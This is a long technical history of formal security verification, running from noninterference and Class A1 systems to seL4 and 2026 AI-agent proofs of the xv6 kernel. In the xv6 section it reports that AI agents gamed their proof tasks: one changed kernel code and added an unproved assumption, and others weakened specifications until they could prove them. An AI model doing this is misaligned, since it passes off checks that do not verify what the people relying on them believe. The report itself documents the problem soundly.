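In flow analysis, the analyst lists everything that might pass from one user to another, then rules out what cannot. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead began by defining what a system must prevent. Under their definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

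They treat the system as a machine with a set of states. When user u gives command c in state s, the machine moves to the state do(s, u, c), and out(s, u) is everything user u can see in state s. Let w be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. Let run(w) be the state that the machine reaches from its initial state after w, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ exactly when, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

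out(run(w), u) = out(run(purge(w, G)), u)

For a multilevel system, the equation must hold for each user u when G contains everyone whose label u's label does not dominate.

The file lock fails this test. Let w consist of two commands: a Secret user opens a notice for reading, then an Unclassified user opens it for writing. The Unclassified user sees a refusal. Purging the Secret user's command leaves only the second command, and the Unclassified user sees the file open. The two sides of the equation differ, so the Secret user interferes. McLean's System Z also fails, because once it has relabelled everything, an Unclassified user can read text that would not exist without a Secret user's earlier commands. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes noninterference as stating a policy without committing the designer to any enforcement mechanism.

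The definition covers only what the function out includes. If out describes the text on a user's screen but not when it appeared, a system can satisfy the equation and still have timing channels. The definition is also absolute, so a channel that leaks one bit a year violates it. Class A1 was more lenient, requiring only that developers search for covert channels and justify any that remained.

### Reducing noninterference to single steps

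Nobody can check the equation for every sequence of commands, since there are infinitely many. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer published an "unwinding" theorem that reduces the problem to single commands, much as the Basic Security Theorem does for secure states. Rushby's version uses a relation between states, written s ~ t, which means that s and t look the same to a given user l. If h is a user who must not interfere with l, it is enough to prove three conditions for all states s and t:

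- **Output consistency:** if s ~ t, then out(s, l) = out(t, l).
- **Step consistency:** if s ~ t, then do(s, u, c) ~ do(t, u, c) for every user u and command c.
- **Local respect:** s ~ do(s, h, c) for every command c.

The proof compares two runs from the same initial state, one with h's commands and one without, and shows that their states continue to look the same to l. When the next command comes from h, only the first run carries it out, and by local respect the result still looks the same to l. When it comes from anyone else, both runs carry it out, and by step consistency the resulting states look the same to l. Output consistency then guarantees that l sees the same output at the end of both runs.

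Designers usually label every variable in the system and count two states as alike if they agree on all the variables that l may read. This method exposes the file lock's channel whichever label the designer gives the in-use mark. If the mark is Unclassified, the Secret user changes it by opening the notice, which violates local respect. If the mark is Secret, two states that differ only in the mark look the same to the Unclassified user, but that user's attempt to open the notice for writing succeeds in one and fails in the other, which violates step consistency. Lampson's remedy satisfies both conditions if the mark is Secret, because the Unclassified user's attempt then succeeds in both states.

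Badly chosen labels can make a harmless system fail the conditions, producing false alarms as flow analysis does. Gligor thought the method was better suited to the isolation of trusted processes than to kernels with many shared variables. In 1993 he knew of no automated tools that could apply it to a system of significant size.

Downgrading is another difficulty. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt trusted processes from the policy and wanted designers to state exactly what each one may do. For example, a policy might let Top Secret information reach a Confidential user only through a downgrading program. According to Rushby, their first method for expressing such policies was wrong, and Haigh and Young produced the first satisfactory one. Rushby also argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was incorrect, and he checked a replacement by machine. The policy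 still does not determine what the downgrader should release, so somebody has to specify that separately.

### Why a correct implementation can leak

Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so each command in each state has exactly one result. Specifications, however, often leave some choices to programmers, and an implementation counts as correct if the specification allows everything it does. Computer scientists call the step from such a specification to an implementation refinement. The resulting implementation can violate an information-flow property that the specification satisfies.

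Suppose a kernel call returns a number to an Unclassified program, and the specification allows either 0 or 1. The system also stores a secret bit, h. One programmer implements the call so that it always returns 0, and another implements it so that it returns h.

| Secret bit h | Specification allows | First implementation returns | Second implementation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
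| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the specification, the possible results are the same whether h is 0 or 1, so an analyst can prove that the result reveals nothing about h. Both implementations are correct, because each returns only permitted values, but the second reveals h completely. Morgan (2006) gives the general form of this "refinement paradox", in which a program that may choose any value is refined into one that copies the hidden value. Morgan (2009) gives an even simpler version, in which a secret with two possible values is reduced to one possible value and is therefore no longer secret.

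A programmer can introduce a leak without malice. For example, a specification might allow the create operation to return any number not yet issued at the caller's level. A single counter for the whole system satisfies this specification because it never repeats a number, but gaps between the numbers issued at the Unclassified level reveal how many files Secret users have created.

One response is to blame the specification. McIver (2003), in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, quotes Bill Roscoe's remark that it would be sophistry to call "a process which is allowed to behave as though it were insecure" secure. On this view, a specification is secure only if all its correct implementations are secure, so designers must remove any choice that a secret could influence. Morgan instead looked for a stricter kind of refinement that also preserves the observer's ignorance.

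The Bell–LaPadula properties do not have this weakness because they apply to each state separately. If every state that the specification allows is secure, every state that a correct implementation reaches is secure too. Noninterference depends on the whole set of possible behaviors, which an implementation changes whenever it settles a choice that the specification left open.

A perfect mapping from a Class A1 system's FTLS to its code would therefore preserve the access rules, but might not preserve the results of the covert channel analysis. The code proofs proposed for Class A2 would not have been enough either if they showed only that the code did what the FTLS allowed. A developer would also have had to write an FTLS without such choices or analyse the flows again in the code. Researchers later had to solve the same problem in the information-flow proof for seL4. In 1993, Gligor knew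 of no formal method for showing that the flows in a specification matched those in the code.

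## The systems built for Class A1 and why the class was abandoned, 1984 to the present

Few developers got far enough to face this problem. As of December 1991, more than eight years after the Orange Book first appeared, the list of evaluated products in NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992) had only two Class A1 entries, Honeywell's SCOMP and a Boeing local network. BLACKER, which protected a military network, also received an A1 rating in 1991, and Gemini Computers' GEMSOS kernel received one in 1994. Two more projects, LOCK and DEC's VAX security kernel, did much of the required work but never completed an evaluation.

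| System | Developer | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Honeywell | A minicomputer for users with different clearances | A1 in December 1984; fewer than 30 sold |
| BLACKER | System Development Corporation | Devices to secure the Defense Data Network | A1 in 1991 |
| MLS LAN | Boeing | A local network for computers and terminals at different levels | A1 in 1991, as a network component |
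| GEMSOS | Gemini Computers | A kernel for Intel processors | A1 in 1994, as a network component |
| VAX security kernel | DEC | A kernel for time-sharing on VAX computers | Cancelled after field tests |
| LOCK | Honeywell, later Secure Computing | A Unix-compatible system with a separate security processor | No evaluation; became a mail guard in 1994 |

### SCOMP and the first evaluations

SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor) was a 16-bit minicomputer with a modified processor and an extra hardware module. The module divided memory into segments, enforced protection rings (nested levels of privilege, with the kernel innermost), and controlled input and output so that programs could not use devices to bypass the limits on their memory access. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and the trusted software outside it, which also had to be correct,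 had about 10,000 lines of C.

Proving the design took much work. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an account of tools that were slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, which left many parts to "tedious hand analysis". Schaefer recalls that the evaluation uncovered technical problems, which Honeywell corrected, but that arguments about the Orange Book's imprecise wording wasted a great deal of time. In one A1 evaluation, presumably SCOMP's, the evaluators had so little guidance that they could not tell when they had checked enough, and Schaefer had to press the center's senior managers to decide.

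The Orange Book's first draft, in 1982, had named three other candidates for A1, none of which reached it. One was KVM/370, a kernel that ran several virtual machines on an IBM mainframe and kept them apart by label. Schaefer thought it met all of A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification. But several people could share one virtual machine, and the kernel could not trace a file access to the person who made it. It therefore failed requirements from Classes C1 and C2 and would have received a D.

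### Three network systems

BLACKER began in 1984 and received its rating after five years of evaluation. Its developers had trouble applying the Bell–LaPadula model because it is not always clear what counts as a subject or an object in a network. They also considered a single security policy covering both access and encryption, but they found no example of a working product with a formally specified cryptographic design and decided that A1 did not require one. The proof therefore left out the encryption functions, although weakly encrypted traffic can leak even if every label is correct.

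To keep specifications and code from diverging again, the System Development Corporation taught formal notation to BLACKER's programmers and trained the formal specialists to use the programmers' tools. The specialists' reviews found many problems early. The specialists still had to write and prove each specification about three times, on average, before they found a level of detail that was useful and that they could prove.

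Boeing's network consisted of nodes called Secure Network Servers, joined by fibre-optic or coaxial cable. Each node could connect terminals, computers and video equipment. Every label had a secrecy part and an integrity part, with 8 levels and 256 categories, so the network already had something like the trust labels that Jelen wanted for Class A2. The formal evaluation ran from October 1988 to 1991. The NSA rated the product only as a component that enforces label rules and identifies users. A complete A1 network would also need a suitable management node and suitable attached computers.

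Roger Schell, who helped write the Orange Book, co-founded Gemini Computers and designed the GEMSOS kernel. It used the segments and protection rings that Intel, influenced by Multics, had built into its processors. Schell told Muehlhauser that few operating systems ever used this hardware and Intel got little return on its investment. In 2004 Schaefer wrote that essentially no commercial system then in use offered protection equivalent to that of GEMSOS or Multics.

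### DEC's cancelled kernel

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived its VAX security kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field tests outside the company began only in late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal top-level specification (FTLS) would have been more than 12,000 lines long, but the team never finished it. One developer admitted that the formal work and the programming had never achieved "ideal coupling". The team was still confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

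By the time of the field tests, the VAX model that DEC's system was designed for was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To finish sooner, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers had also replaced time-sharing machines with workstations. DEC had plans to address these problems, but Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that sales would never repay the cost and cancelled the project.

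### What formal assurance cost on LOCK

LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, has the best published accounts of any of these projects. Smith (2001) based *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* on timesheets that government auditors had checked. The Orange Book's issuer, by then called the National Computer Security Center, wanted a general-purpose system that met or exceeded A1 and ran at least 80 percent as fast as a comparable Unix machine. Development from 1987 to 1992 cost about $23 million.

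In LOCK, a separate processor called SIDEARM made all access decisions and recorded most of them for audit. A modified version of Unix ran outside the trusted computing base (TCB), with a separate copy for each user and level, so even its "superuser" had to obey the label rules. LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the manufacturer's own Unix, though it had the advantage of a second processor.

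Fewer than 1,000 lines of LOCK's code ran with the processor's full privileges, but the whole TCB had 115,887 lines. A line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so the TCB was probably larger than GCOS III, the operating system that the Anderson panel had considered far too big to analyse.

The project's software took 211,391 hours of work, including 64,448 to write the TCB's code. Formal specification, proof and matching the specifications to the code took another 37,581 hours, which added 58 percent to the work on the TCB. Smith thinks this percentage may be somewhat too high, because the comparison leaves out the TCB's share of testing and other system-wide work. But LOCK never completed the A1 requirements, and doing so would have taken more work.

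LOCK's policy model used noninterference, and the team wrote its specifications in Gypsy. Of the 33,895 lines of Gypsy, 61 percent were lemmas, intermediate statements needed only to help the automatic prover. The proofs ran so slowly that one mathematician used three computers to check three of them at once. The team was also unsure whether Gypsy's checking was sound, but the proofs were too long to repeat by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians. These showed more clearly why the design was secure, though a reader might miss an error that a machine would catch.

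At first the programmers and the mathematicians worked from different descriptions of the design, which made it hard to cooperate. The team replaced these with a shared description that listed states, outputs and errors in terms the programmers recognised. The mathematicians could easily translate it into Gypsy and update the Gypsy version when the design changed. This kept the FTLS close to the design, but its link to the code remained weak, because the team mapped the FTLS to the code only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services. For one service, the team also ran the same tests on the code and on a simulation of the FTLS and compared the results.

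There were too few mathematicians to finish the proofs before programming began, so they worked on the proofs during system testing, when the code was nearly complete. Most of the errors the proofs revealed were in the requirements and the design, so they took more work to correct than those found by testing.

### Which flaws the proofs found

Smith also recorded how the team discovered flaws in LOCK's multilevel security, meaning the mechanisms that enforce the label rules.

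| Activity | Share of multilevel flaws found | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities found 68 percent of these flaws in 47 percent of the hours. The hours for the proofs, which appear especially efficient, exclude the work of writing the formal specifications they required. The comparison is also unfair to testing, because testers spent their hours on every kind of fault and the table includes only one kind. LOCK's testers also never systematically tried every access at every level. When the team later ran such a test on LOCK's successor, they found numerous flaws in the multilevel mechanisms.

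That successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between Secret and unclassified networks. LOCK was too unreliable for serious use, so about half of the work on the guard went into making it faster and more dependable. The guard cost about another $9 million, and the first one went into service in 1994. During one 90-day period, the project found about 205 flaws, only 24 of which concerned multilevel security. The formal team found 39 of the 205, or 19 percent, with a third to a half as much effort as the testers. The team had no formal requirements for reliability or performance, so its methods could not reveal failures in either.

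A more basic problem was that the original proof was irrelevant to the guard's main job, which was to let messages leave a Secret network. To do this, the guard's mail software had to bypass the label rules, as the print spooler does in the Bell–LaPadula model, and users had to review each outgoing message and confirm that it was unclassified. The proof showed only that the system enforced the label rules except where privileged software bypassed them. In later releases, the team extended the formal policy to specify how the guard itself should behave, which made the proofs useful again.

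Secure Computing, the company Honeywell had created from the LOCK team, never sought an A1 rating for either system. It was small and struggling, and feared that evaluators would demand expensive revisions. Instead, it gave its specifications and proofs to customers, who used them and independent tests to approve the guard for their own sites.

### A market of one main customer

Other vendors had already reached a similar judgement about A1. When Honeywell redesigned SCOMP for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at most 5 percent more sales than a B3 rating. Honeywell stopped its formal work and submitted the new system, the XTS-200, for a B3 rating.

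Government buyers often asked for strong security and then did without it. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Pottinger of requests for proposals that implied strict requirements, which officials later waived or weakened. Schaefer could not persuade even the center's own director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product from their own list.

Military organisations also found a cheaper way to keep classified data separate. They bought ordinary personal computers, gave each classification level its own network, and had staff carry disks and tapes between networks, a practice known as "sneakernet". This was awkward and risky, but it required no multilevel computer. Smith writes that by 1991 LOCK was "a solution looking for a problem". Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* also states that high development costs and a small number of users kept multilevel security out of commercial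 products.

Customers outside government had little reason to buy A1 systems. Banks cared more about improper changes to their data than about disclosure, and they had no system of clearances for labels to enforce. Products in Division C were enough for most of them. Vendors therefore had to recover the costs of the few A1 systems from a handful of sales, which kept prices high and drove more buyers away.

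### Slow evaluations and export controls

Long evaluations made the market problem worse, because a product could be out of date before it received a rating. When the Orange Book's wording was unclear, the center's evaluators wrote an interpretation that guided later cases. Schaefer recalls that each one took weeks, months or years to settle. Meanwhile, a developer might have to choose an architecture without knowing whether the evaluators would accept it. The interpretations also tended to add requirements, so the standard became harder to meet while a product was being evaluated. Some vendors abandoned projects because the hardware had become obsolete.

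NSA conceded in its 1992 catalogue that the rated version of a product was almost never the current one. It had introduced a programme that let vendors extend a rating to new versions by documenting and analysing every change, but only for Classes C2 and B1. Vendors of A1 systems could not use it, although they had the most evidence to update.

Export controls limited sales abroad. DEC's developers called the State Department's rules for B3 and A1 operating systems "extremely onerous" and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The controls probably mattered a good deal to DEC, which sold computers around the world. They do not explain why Honeywell chose B3 over A1, since they applied to both classes, or why American agencies, which needed no export licence, bought so little.

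### Whether the government drove vendors out

Schell gave Muehlhauser a more critical account, in which the government discouraged the industry it had set out to create. An agency can persuade buyers to wait by promising approved products of its own, and a vendor with a product already on sale may not survive the delay. Schell's main example is MISSI, a 1990s NSA programme for multilevel security. According to Schell, David Bell reported that Dan Schnackenberg of Boeing believed MISSI had put all the Class A1 vendors out of business. Schell named five other government programmes and said that none of the six ever delivered a Class A1 system.

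One of the five was SELinux, the NSA's security extension for the Linux operating system. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, complained that SELinux had replaced work like LOCK and that formal assurance had gone "down the toilet".

Schell also suspected that several groups benefited from weak security. Security companies earn money from flaws in ordinary products, and defence contractors can charge for solving the same problem again on each project. Researchers may prefer a problem to stay open. An intelligence agency can exploit weaknesses in other people's computers, so it has a reason not to want them fixed. As an example of commercial resistance, Schell mentioned a group of large international companies that had tried to develop a highly secure system for managing encryption keys but gave up because they thought the opposing interests were too strong.

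This evidence consists mostly of recollections, several of them second-hand, and Schell had co-founded one of the affected vendors. The 1990s MISSI programme also came too late to explain SCOMP's poor sales or Honeywell's turn to B3, and DEC's kernel was near the end of its life before MISSI could have affected it. The explanation fits Boeing and Gemini better, because they received their ratings in 1991 and 1994 and then had to sell their products while the NSA was promising alternatives.

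Lipner's explanation has stronger support, since DEC and Honeywell independently reached the same conclusion from their own sales prospects. But it is compatible with Schell's. The main customer for A1 systems was the US government, which also ran the slow evaluations, restricted exports and let its own buyers waive the requirements. A vendor could correctly conclude that the market was too small while the government was largely responsible for its size.

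### The Common Criteria and EAL7

Several allied countries set up their own evaluation schemes, but some of their specialists thought the Orange Book had made proof unnecessarily difficult. Its higher classes required more functions as well as more evidence, so a simple device with one well-proved function could not earn a high rating. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the national schemes during the 1990s, separated the requirements for functions from those for evidence. A document called a protection profile lists the functions that a type of product needs, and an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, sets how much evidence the developer must supply. The Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002.

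The new scheme revived the flexible approach that Schell had successfully opposed in 1982. Schaefer still considered it harmful twenty years later, because it could produce a huge number of slightly different requirements that even sophisticated buyers would struggle to compare.

*Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) compares the evidence required at the three highest levels. EAL5 requires semi-formal descriptions of the specification and the design. EAL6 adds a formal statement of the requirements, and EAL7 also requires the specification and the design to be formal. Evidence about the implementation is informal at all three levels.

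EAL7 is the closest counterpart to Class A1, and neither requires a proof of the code. However, an EAL7 rating does not imply any particular functions, while an A1 system had to provide labels, passwords, audit records and everything else that the Orange Book required. Some data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction, have reached EAL7 because they contain so little to specify and prove.

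### The separation kernel profile

The NSA tried to combine high assurance with a small set of functions in its protection profile for separation kernels, published in 2007. A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and allows only the information flows that its configuration permits. The kernel doesn't have to handle files or clearances. Programs running in the partitions can enforce more detailed rules, and each program can be small enough to examine separately. According to Heiser, the profile was meant for evaluations at EAL6 and EAL7.

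Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B earned a certificate against the profile in 2008, at level EAL6+. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, explaining that meeting it did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. Even if a kernel enforces its partitions perfectly, secrets can leak through a badly chosen configuration or a faulty program trusted to move data between partitions. Orange Book evaluations had avoided some of this uncertainty because they covered a complete system, including its trusted programs.

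In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership, which the NSA runs, now approves a protection profile for each type of product, such as operating systems or firewalls. Each profile specifies the functions and the tests, and a product must match it exactly. Agencies generally have to choose evaluated products for national security systems. Laboratories can complete these evaluations much faster than the old center did, and the results are easier to compare. But a vendor cannot use this process to claim a higher level such as EAL7, so a vendor that proves its design receives no better rating than one that only passes the tests.

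### What remains of the A1 requirements

The letter ratings are no longer in use. According to Cryptosmith, the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has replaced the earlier process for approving computer installations. Under this framework, an agency chooses security controls for each system from a catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. The fifth revision, issued in 2020, still contains the main elements of Class A1.

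| Class A1 requirement | Control in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| A formal policy model, with a proof that it is consistent and sufficient | SA-17(1), Formal Policy Model |
| An FTLS that agrees with the model and accurately describes the finished system | SA-17(3), Formal Correspondence |
| A mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse | AC-25, Reference Monitor |
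| A search for covert channels, with estimates of their bandwidth | SC-31, Covert Channel Analysis |

The wording of SA-17(3) differs little from the Orange Book's. Both require a specification of exceptions, error messages and effects. SA-17(3) requires proof "to the extent feasible" that the specification agrees with the model, and allows informal arguments for the rest. It also requires the developer to describe any security mechanisms that the specification leaves out.

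None of the four controls is in the sets that NIST recommends for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency can add the controls to a contract, but it then has to find a developer who can supply the evidence and specialists who can judge it. Under the Orange Book, buyers did not have to do this work, because the center evaluated a product once and published the rating for everyone.

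The successors of the Standard Mail Guard, now called cross-domain solutions, transfer data between networks of different classification and are subject to separate rules. A 2015 Defense Department instruction governs how the department selects and approves them, and an NSA office sets technical requirements under a programme called Raise the Bar. Laboratories test each design before the office adds it to a list of approved devices, and each site must also get permission to connect one.

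Raise the Bar requires the filters that inspect data to be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and impossible to bypass. The second and fourth conditions come directly from the reference monitor. The other two mean that a cross-domain device passes data through several separately built filters, so that a flaw in one should not be enough to cause a leak. The designers of an A1 system instead tried to make one mechanism small enough to prove correct.

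## Proofs that reach the running code, from seL4 to proofs written by AI, 2009–2026

The idea of building one mechanism small enough to prove correct was applied to running code in 2009. On 29 July, according to the seL4 project's own history, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 operating system kernel does only what its specification allows. Class A1 had relied on an informal mapping for this step. Later proofs extended the result to security properties and to the compiled program. The proofs took many years of specialists' work. In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs about complete systems in weeks or months.

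seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it manages only memory, threads of execution and messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. To use an object, a thread needs a capability, a token that names the object and the operations its holder may perform. A thread's capabilities correspond roughly to its row in the Anderson panel's table of permissions.

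### How the proof connects the specification to the code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three versions of the kernel. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines defines what each call does. An executable specification of 13,000 lines adds the data structures and algorithms. The third version is the kernel itself, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The team first wrote the executable specification as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, so they could run programs on it in a simulator. They then translated it automatically into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people guide the argument and a small trusted core checks every step.

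The team proved that the executable specification keeps to the abstract one, and that the C code keeps to the executable one. Let R(a, c) mean that state c of the more detailed version represents state a of the more abstract version. The proof must show, for all such a and c:

if the detailed version can move from c to c′, the abstract version can move from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′).

If the programmer of the imaginary call open_write reversed the label comparison, the code would grant an access that the specification refuses. No permitted a′ would represent the resulting state, so the proof would fail. The seL4 proof also covers anything the hardware permits user programs to do, so it applies to malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It shows that the kernel never crashes and that every call eventually returns.

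Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, for example that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. To make the proofs easier, the team designed the kernel to run on one processor and mostly keep interrupts off while it works. This removes most chances for another program to change a table between a check and the action that depends on it.

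### What the proof cost and what it found

The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. LOCK's unfinished formal work had taken about 21 person-years, counting 1,800 hours as a person-year, on a trusted computing base more than ten times as large.

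NICTA (2009) put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL6. The second figure is only an industry rule of thumb, $10,000 per line, multiplied by the number of lines in the kernel, so it is weak evidence that proof was cheaper.

Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 found earlier through student projects and work on moving the kernel to another processor. Many were simple slips, but Klein and colleagues report that they were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. One part of the code, for example, compared a value from the interrupt controller with the wrong "no interrupt" signal. NICTA also counted about 150 bugs each in the design and the specification. The specification therefore had about as many bugs as the code, and the team found them largely because they had to reconcile the specification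 with a second description.

Some changes required much more proof work than others. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces took another 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof.

### From correct code to secure code

A kernel can match its specification and still leak secrets if the specification allows it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues therefore report two further proofs about the abstract specification in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014).

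The first concerns changes to data. The designer of a system sorts threads and objects into groups and draws a graph of what each group may do to the others. For a suitable graph, the team proved that no call by an untrusted thread can give that thread more authority than the graph allows, and that the thread can change only what the graph permits. The graph must not let one group pass capabilities to another, or let an untrusted thread's group control another group. Under these conditions, the proof does not have to settle whether a right can leak in an arbitrary system, which Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown to be undecidable. The theorem can leave out trusted threads, but their programs then need separate proofs, as trusted subjects do in the Bell–LaPadula model.

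This proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could reason about the short specification and carry the result over to the C code through the existing proof.

The second proof, of noninterference, took about 40.7 person-months. It divides the system into partitions and compares two runs. To check what partition P can learn while partition Q is running, it starts from two states that look the same to P. If Q may send information to P, the states must also look the same to Q. They may differ in every other way, but after one step from each, the results must still look the same to P.

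The kernel as first verified would not have passed, because its scheduler could let activity in one partition affect when another ran. The team replaced that scheduler with one that runs the partitions in a fixed order. They also removed every choice visible to a partition that the specification had left open, because a correct implementation could have leaked secrets through such choices. Making the specification deterministic and repairing the earlier proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much work as the confidentiality proofs.

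The theorem also limits how people can use the kernel. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. No partition may have the power to destroy a resource it shares with another.

### The compiled program and the remaining assumptions

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. To remove that assumption, the team used a separately tested mathematical model of the ARM processor to work out what each compiled function does, then used automatic provers to compare the result with the C code. This succeeded with the GCC compiler at a modest optimisation setting for every function in the original proof except those that deal directly with the hardware. At the setting normally used to build seL4, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions, so in 2014 the fully checked binary was somewhat slower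 than the one people usually ran.

An earlier experiment shows why this step matters. The team compiled the verified kernel with a compiler that already had its own correctness proof, and the kernel crashed. The cause was in the instructions to the linker, the program that combines the compiled parts. Those instructions relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee.

Other assumptions remained:

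- The hardware works as its makers describe.
- The hand-written assembly code is correct, including the code that saves and restores a program's registers.
- The 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct. Without them, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of verified C.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- Devices do not write to memory on their own, a technique called direct memory access (DMA).

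The information-flow proof does not model time, so it does not rule out timing channels. It also does not cover storage channels in hardware that the model omits and the kernel never reads. The correctness proof shows that every call returns, but not how soon. The first timing analysis gave a worst-case delay of about one second, and Klein and colleagues had to redesign parts of the kernel to bring the calculated limit below half a millisecond.

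### seL4 beside Class A1 and the proposed Class A2

| Requirement | Class | seL4 by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Design matches the security model, by formal and informal techniques | A1 | Machine-checked proofs of integrity and information flow |
| Source code matches the design, by an informal mapping | A1 (A2 adds formal techniques) | Machine-checked proof for 7,500 lines of C |
| Object code matches the source, by an informal mapping | A2 | Automatic proof for most functions |
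| Evidence that the compiler is correct | A2 | Unnecessary where the binary proof succeeds |
| Search for storage and timing channels | A1 | Proof against storage channels within the model; nothing on timing |
| Trust labels that record how reliable data is | A2 | Proof of who can change data, but no such labels |
| Login, sensitivity labels and audit records | A1 | Left to programs outside the kernel |
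| Detection of hardware failures | A2 | Hardware assumed correct |
| Cleared developers in a trusted facility | A2 | Nothing |
| Trusted distribution | A1 | Nothing |

seL4 goes well beyond both classes in linking the design to the machine code. Boyer and Moore had wanted a reason to trust the running program, and this proof largely supplies one. It also addresses the altered compiler that adds a trap door to a clean kernel. The extra instructions would let the binary do something that the C code forbids, so the comparison would fail for that function.

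The comparison is less favourable for the system as a whole. Someone who builds a classified system on seL4 has to write the login, label and audit functions and prove them separately. The theorems also do not protect a customer who receives a program other than the one that was proved, which is the threat behind A1's rule on trusted distribution. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how attackers put malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded them. In the later XZ Utils case, an attacker won the trust of volunteer maintainers, then hid a back door in test files and build scripts.

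### AI agents prove a Unix kernel

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. They first posted the work in September 2026 and extended it in October. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. It was not designed to be verified. It runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system, both of which were left out of seL4's proof.

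The main theorem shows that the invariants of the kernel, given the exact bytes of its compiled code and the initial disk, hold in every possible run of a modelled RISC-V computer, even if the power fails at any moment. Another theorem shows that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the console can show only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. To prove this, the researchers also had to verify the command interpreter and several other programs. The proofs cover the boot code, the assembly code, address translation and DMA, all of which the seL4 team had wholly or partly assumed.

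The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant. Tools generated about a fifth of these lines. The agents, copies of Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the rest by editing files, running the proof checker and trying again. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words, and paid less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus computer rental.

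The researchers mostly did the design. The agents were good at proving a clear statement about one function but poor at finding the right concepts. For the file system, the agents first wrote specifications in terms of individual disk blocks. These specifications grew until the agents could no longer finish the proofs, and progress resumed only when the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. Agents also tried to make their task easier. One missed a bug in the kernel, then changed the code and added an unproved assumption to get past the difficulty. Others weakened a specification until they could prove it. This happened less often once the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files.

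The project found ten bugs in the kernel and one in its text-search program. In one kernel bug, a processor could run leftover instructions from an earlier program because the kernel did not tell it to discard its stored copies of them. In another, a call to stop process 0 marked an unused slot, so some future process would die as soon as it started. This bug broke none of the kernel's invariants. The researchers noticed it when they wrote down what the call was supposed to do.

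### Errors in the model of the hardware

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a bug in the official RISC-V model that their proof relies on, because the bug kept them from completing the proof. In the model, one core could restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. If a model allows harmful behavior that cannot happen on real hardware, the proof is likely to fail. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a proof can succeed on a model that rules out harmful behavior that can happen on real hardware.

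To look for such errors, the researchers ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and checked whether their model could produce the same results. They found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the model's disk handled requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes did not. The board could also keep running old instructions after a program had overwritten them. The September version of the proof did not model this behaviour, so a kernel that mishandled it could still have satisfied the theorem. The researchers have since corrected the model and the kernel, but tests cannot rule out remaining discrepancies.

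The proofs also do not show that the system ever produces output, although anyone can run it and see that it does. More seriously for classified data, the proofs include no noninterference result, so one process could leak information to another without contradicting any theorem.

### From an application to a chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a one-person project. Hickey, a specialist who had built a proof system two decades earlier, directed five long-running AI agents for five weeks, mostly on a large body of number theory. In the final week they built a small computer system consisting of a compiler, a program that runs several tasks at once, and a RISC-V processor. Hickey submitted the processor design to a shared manufacturing run in August 2026. The chips are due in May 2027, so nobody has tested one.

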